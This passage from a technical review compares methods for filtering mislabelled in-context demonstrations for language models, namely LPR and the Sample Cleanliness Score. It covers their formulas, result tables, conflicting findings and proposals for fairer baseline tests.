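| 40% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 60% | 21% | 37% | 37% |
| 70% | 35% | 51% | 58% |
| 80% | 53% | 67% | 71% |
| 90% | 75% | 83% | 88% |

The filter removes most of the damage at 20% noise but very little at 90%, where 59% of groups contain no correct pair. With TopK selection, the average gain falls from about 10 points at 60% irrelevant noise to 0.9 points at 90%. Even a perfect ranking by perplexity couldn't prevent most of this decline.

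Consistent human errors could cause problems at a much lower noise ratio, because similar questions with the same wrong answer would be neighbours. Most of a group could then be wrong even if the pool had few errors.

Gao and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs with the lowest perplexity from a larger set of about 100 candidates. At 60% irrelevant noise, this global ranking scored 30.2 on average, against 27.9 for LPR. A set of 100 would still contain about 40 correct pairs, while a group of five may contain none. With a clean pool, global ranking scored lower than LPR (40.7 against 43.0), probably because pairs chosen by perplexity across many topics are less similar to the test question. Global ranking took 3.05 hours, compared with 0.57 for LPR.

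LPR helped larger models more. At 60% irrelevant noise, it recovered 6% of the points lost to noise with OPT-1.3B, 24% with OPT-2.7B and 33% with OPT-6.7B. Perhaps a small model's perplexity separates correct answers from wrong ones less well. This seems likelier than Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a small model can't judge how similar two pairs are, because they used BERT to measure similarity.

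### The Sample Cleanliness Score

Liang and colleagues avoid the dilution problem by measuring the loss on the answer alone. For a question x and an answer y with T tokens, the conditional loss is

$$L(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

On Natural Questions, even this loss overlapped heavily between correct and wrong answers. One reason is that a common phrase has a fairly low loss after almost any question. The filter therefore also calculates the unconditional loss L(y), which is the loss on the same answer with no question in front of it, and divides:

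$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y)}$$

A low ratio means the question makes the answer much easier to predict. Suppose a common but wrong answer has a conditional loss of 4 and an unconditional loss of 5, while a rare but correct answer to the same question has losses of 5 and 12. The wrong answer has the lower conditional loss, but the correct answer has the lower ratio, at 0.42 compared with 0.80.

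The ratio still varies by topic. With the small model Gemma-2b, correct answers to date questions had higher ratios on average than correct answers about sports teams. The ratios of correct dates also overlapped more with those of wrong answers about sports teams. A single cut-off for the whole pool would therefore discard many correct dates.

To correct for this, the filter pairs each question with N substitute answers $y'_1,\dots,y'_N$, drawn at random from a collection of other answers, and averages their ratios:

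$$\Phi(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(y'_j\mid x)$$

The Sample Cleanliness Score is this average divided by the ratio of the actual answer:

$$I(x,y)=\frac{\Phi(x)}{R(y\mid x)}=\Phi(x)\,\frac{L(y)}{L(y\mid x)}$$

An answer that fits the question no better than a random substitute should score about 1, and a better fit gives a higher score. With invented losses and an average ratio of 0.8 for the substitutes, the organ question gives:

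| Answer | Conditional loss | Unconditional loss | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cells | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| tissues | 4.0 | 9.0 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Earth | 5.6 | 7.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

The plausible wrong answer falls between the other two, which makes relevant noise harder to detect.

Liang and colleagues use the same 50 substitutes for every pair in a dataset. The average then depends only on the question, so it can make scores for different questions more comparable but can't change which of two answers to the same question scores higher. On Natural Questions, the final scores separated correct and wrong pairs much better than the conditional loss did, though it isn't obvious that random substitutes capture what makes dates harder to predict than sports teams.

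The extra accuracy takes more computation. Scoring the SQuAD pool with 50 substitutes per question requires about a million conditional losses, whereas LPR needs at most 20,000 perplexities. Liang and colleagues found that fewer substitutes worked about as well, and that a much smaller model could do the scoring. On SciQ with TopK selection and 60% relevant noise, the final score was 74.0 when the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo did the filtering and 75.2 when Llama 2 did. The relative difference was larger on Natural Questions, where the scores were 13.8 and 15.6.

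### Sorting the pool into two groups

The filter sets its cut-off using a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes that the scores come from two overlapping normal distributions, one for correct pairs and one for wrong pairs. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts from a guess about the two distributions and calculates the probability that each pair belongs to each distribution. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the distributions' means, spreads and sizes, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

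The distribution with the lower mean represents the wrong pairs. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_c$ are the estimated shares of wrong and correct pairs, and $f_w$ and $f_c$ the densities of their scores, the probability that a pair with score I is wrong is

$$q(I)=\frac{\pi_w f_w(I)}{\pi_w f_w(I)+\pi_c f_c(I)}$$

The filter deletes pairs for which this probability is above 50%, and the ordinary selection method then chooses from what is left.

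For example, suppose correct pairs have a mean score of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and wrong pairs have a mean of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If 60% of the pool is wrong, the "tissues" pair, which scores 1.8, has a 75% probability of being wrong, and the filter deletes it. If only 20% of the pool is wrong, the same score gives a probability of 33%, and the filter keeps the pair. The method adjusts to the noise ratio without needing it as an input, and it doesn't require most pairs to be correct.

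A mixture model with two groups divides the pool in two even when every demonstration is correct. The filter may then delete correct demonstrations that have lower scores. Those with unusual answers are the most likely to be deleted, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for specialised subjects.

The filter also misses some long wrong answers. On WebQuestions with 40% relevant noise, 36% of the wrong pairs it kept had answers longer than seven tokens, compared with 12% of those it caught.

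Kang and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the pairs instead of deleting them. Their method, rectification, fine-tunes a model such as GPT-2 to replace doubtful labels, which requires extra compute. They designed it for classification, where the replacement label comes from a short list.

### Results that conflict

Gao and colleagues found that, with four demonstrations, LPR improved the score in all 72 comparisons with added noise on the four question-answering datasets. Liang and colleagues compared LPR with their own filter and found that LPR often made the score worse. The table shows the results for TopK selection. The unfiltered scores differ between the studies, so each filtered score is best compared with the unfiltered score from the same study.

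| Dataset and pool | Gao and colleagues, no filter | Gao and colleagues, LPR | Liang and colleagues, no filter | Liang and colleagues, LPR | Liang and colleagues, own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, clean | 20.25 | 19.19 | 17.40 | 12.73 | 16.33 |
| Natural Questions, 60% irrelevant | 5.90 | 9.64 | 9.33 | 10.33 | 15.93 |
| Natural Questions, 60% relevant | 8.50 | 11.98 | 12.33 | 9.47 | 15.87 |
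| WebQuestions, clean | 30.16 | 29.24 | 44.11 | 26.49 | 36.33 |
| WebQuestions, 60% irrelevant | 8.00 | 14.54 | 15.77 | 14.37 | 34.13 |
| WebQuestions, 60% relevant | 18.88 | 21.28 | 21.19 | 14.10 | 30.92 |
| SQuAD, clean | 56.97 | 57.27 | 34.47 | 34.87 | 35.33 |
| SQuAD, 60% irrelevant | 29.10 | 41.30 | 24.63 | 21.93 | 36.80 |
| SQuAD, 60% relevant | 41.37 | 48.37 | 29.37 | 24.00 | 35.97 |
| SciQ, clean | 68.62 | 70.06 | 74.14 | 69.20 | 74.66 |
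| SciQ, 60% irrelevant | 29.31 | 48.06 | 36.95 | 41.21 | 74.89 |
| SciQ, 60% relevant | 49.47 | 56.32 | 58.45 | 53.28 | 75.06 |

LPR's largest gain in this table is from the earlier study, where it raises the SciQ score at 60% irrelevant noise by 18.75 points, from 29.31 to 48.06. Part of this gain seems to come from putting the most similar demonstration last after filtering, a step that doesn't involve perplexity. Without this step, the SciQ score is 41.03, a gain of 11.7 points. When Gao and colleagues found neighbours by shared words instead of embeddings, the score was 38.90. On the other three datasets, these variations change the score by less than 2.5 points, so 18.75 is probably a larger gain than a user should expect.

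A long prompt can also score much lower than a short one even after filtering. LPR raises the same SciQ score from 12.87 to 28.10 with eight demonstrations, and from 40.54 to 49.88 with two. Someone who suspects that a pool is very noisy would therefore do better to both filter it and use fewer demonstrations.

In the later study, LPR lowers the score in 46 of 48 comparisons with relevant noise, across the three selection methods. With irrelevant noise, it raises the score in 23 of 48 comparisons, but in none of those with a noise ratio of 20%. This is surprising because LPR should work best when most pairs are correct.

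The results on clean pools are the most informative, because LPR can hardly add wrong answers there. On WebQuestions, TopK leads random selection by 21.5 points without a filter but by only 4.5 when both use LPR. The published rule should replace about 40% or 60% of the demonstrations with neighbours that are still fairly similar, so it shouldn't remove nearly 80% of TopK's lead.

The loss of similarity can't explain the results for random selection, where LPR lowers the clean score from 74.83 to 69.43 on SciQ and from 34.70 to 28.27 on SQuAD. Gao and colleagues found changes of −0.2 and +1.2 points. The most likely explanation is that the two teams implemented LPR or assembled the filtered prompts differently, but neither paper gives enough detail to identify the difference.

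Some of the later LPR scores may also be misprints. On Natural Questions with relevant noise, the scores for TopK and DPP selection are identical to two decimal places at all four noise ratios. On SQuAD, the score drops from 34.87 on clean prompts to 26.13 at 20% irrelevant noise, then hardly changes up to 40%. Correcting these scores wouldn't remove the conflict. Running both teams' code on the same clean prompts and listing every replaced pair would probably show where the two versions differ.

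### How good the later filter is

Filtering demonstrations by Sample Cleanliness Score keeps the SciQ score near 75 at every noise ratio. With TopK selection and 80% irrelevant noise, the score is 75.34 with the filter and 18.56 without it. At 80% relevant noise, it is 74.71 with the filter and 48.22 without it.

These results require very accurate detection. At 80% noise, the SciQ pool contains about 1,210 correct pairs and 4,850 wrong ones. Even if the filter kept every correct pair, it would have to delete almost 99% of the wrong ones to bring the noise down to 5%. That may be possible on SciQ, where the passage usually contains the answer, but Liang and colleagues don't report what share of the wrong pairs the filter deleted.

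Their main results are also somewhat optimistic, because they tested two collections of substitute answers, one from the same dataset and one from other datasets, and reported whichever gave the better final score. A user with no reference answers couldn't make that choice. On Natural Questions and SciQ, where they also report results for the second collection alone, the scores are within a point of the main results. A few are higher, which shouldn't happen if the main table always had the better of the two, so the tables probably come from different runs. The choice can't account for gains of 20 or 50 points, but it could matter on WebQuestions and SQuAD, where they don't report the second collection separately.

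They also set an additional threshold for the mixture model on each dataset, from 4.0 on WebQuestions to 12.5 on SQuAD, without explaining how they chose the values. If they used test scores to choose them, the method might not work as well on a new dataset.

The filter does the clearest harm on clean WebQuestions, where it lowers the TopK score by 18%, from 44.11 to 36.33. With random selection, it raises the score slightly, from 22.64 to 23.41. The filter therefore seems to leave good demonstrations in the pool but delete many that closely resemble the test questions. Deleting 40% to 60% of the noisy WebQuestions pool at random lowered the TopK score by 11% to 24%, so the filter may have deleted about half of the clean pool.

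Interpolating between the clean and 20% results gives the noise rate at which the filter starts to help on this dataset. With TopK selection, this is about 15% for irrelevant noise and 19% for relevant noise. Below these rates, filtering lowers accuracy. For LPR, the figures from Gao and colleagues give much lower break-even rates of about 4% and 8%. A carefully annotated pool could easily have an error rate between these values, so it is worth checking a sample by hand before choosing a filter.

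### Baselines for a fair test

A filter test should start with the unfiltered pool at several noise ratios, including zero. Testing only high ratios hides the harm from deleting correct pairs. The filtered and unfiltered prompts should also order demonstrations by the same rule, or a gain from reordering will look like a gain from filtering.

To measure the effect of shrinking the pool alone, a control should randomly delete as many pairs as the filter does. Liang and colleagues instead randomly deleted a share equal to the noise ratio, which left the clean pool without a control. On clean WebQuestions, a control matched to the filter would show whether the loss of 7.8 points came from how many pairs were deleted or from which ones. For LPR, the equivalent control replaces the same share of demonstrations as LPR does, but with randomly chosen neighbours.

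A perfect filter deletes every wrong pair and no correct ones. The experimenter can build it easily, because they know which pairs they corrupted. Its score is a fairer target than that of the full clean pool, since no filter can restore the correct answers that the corruption replaced. At 80% noise, WebQuestions has only about 250 correct pairs left, and TopK selection will find less similar demonstrations among 250 pairs than among 1,261. The filter from Liang and colleagues scores 29.29 there with irrelevant noise, almost 15 points below the clean pool, but some of that gap is unavoidable. With scores for no filter and a perfect filter, the experimenter can calculate the share of the possible improvement that a filter achieves:

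$$\frac{S_{\text{filter}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

Reporting the share of wrong pairs deleted and the share of correct pairs deleted also helps, because a large loss of correct pairs can go unnoticed in the final score on a dataset like SciQ, where similarity hardly matters. The experimenter should choose both the thresholds and the substitute answers on separate questions before running the final test.

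Filtering demonstrations is worthwhile only if the model then scores higher than it does with no demonstrations. On the two code datasets, the model averages 7.46 BLEU with no demonstrations. With TopK selection and 60% irrelevant noise, it averages 9.96 without a filter and 23.93 with LPR, so filtering is clearly worthwhile there. On Natural Questions, LPR raises exact match from 5.90 to 9.64 under the same conditions. If the model scored 12 there with only an instruction to answer briefly, deleting the demonstrations would be better than filtering them.
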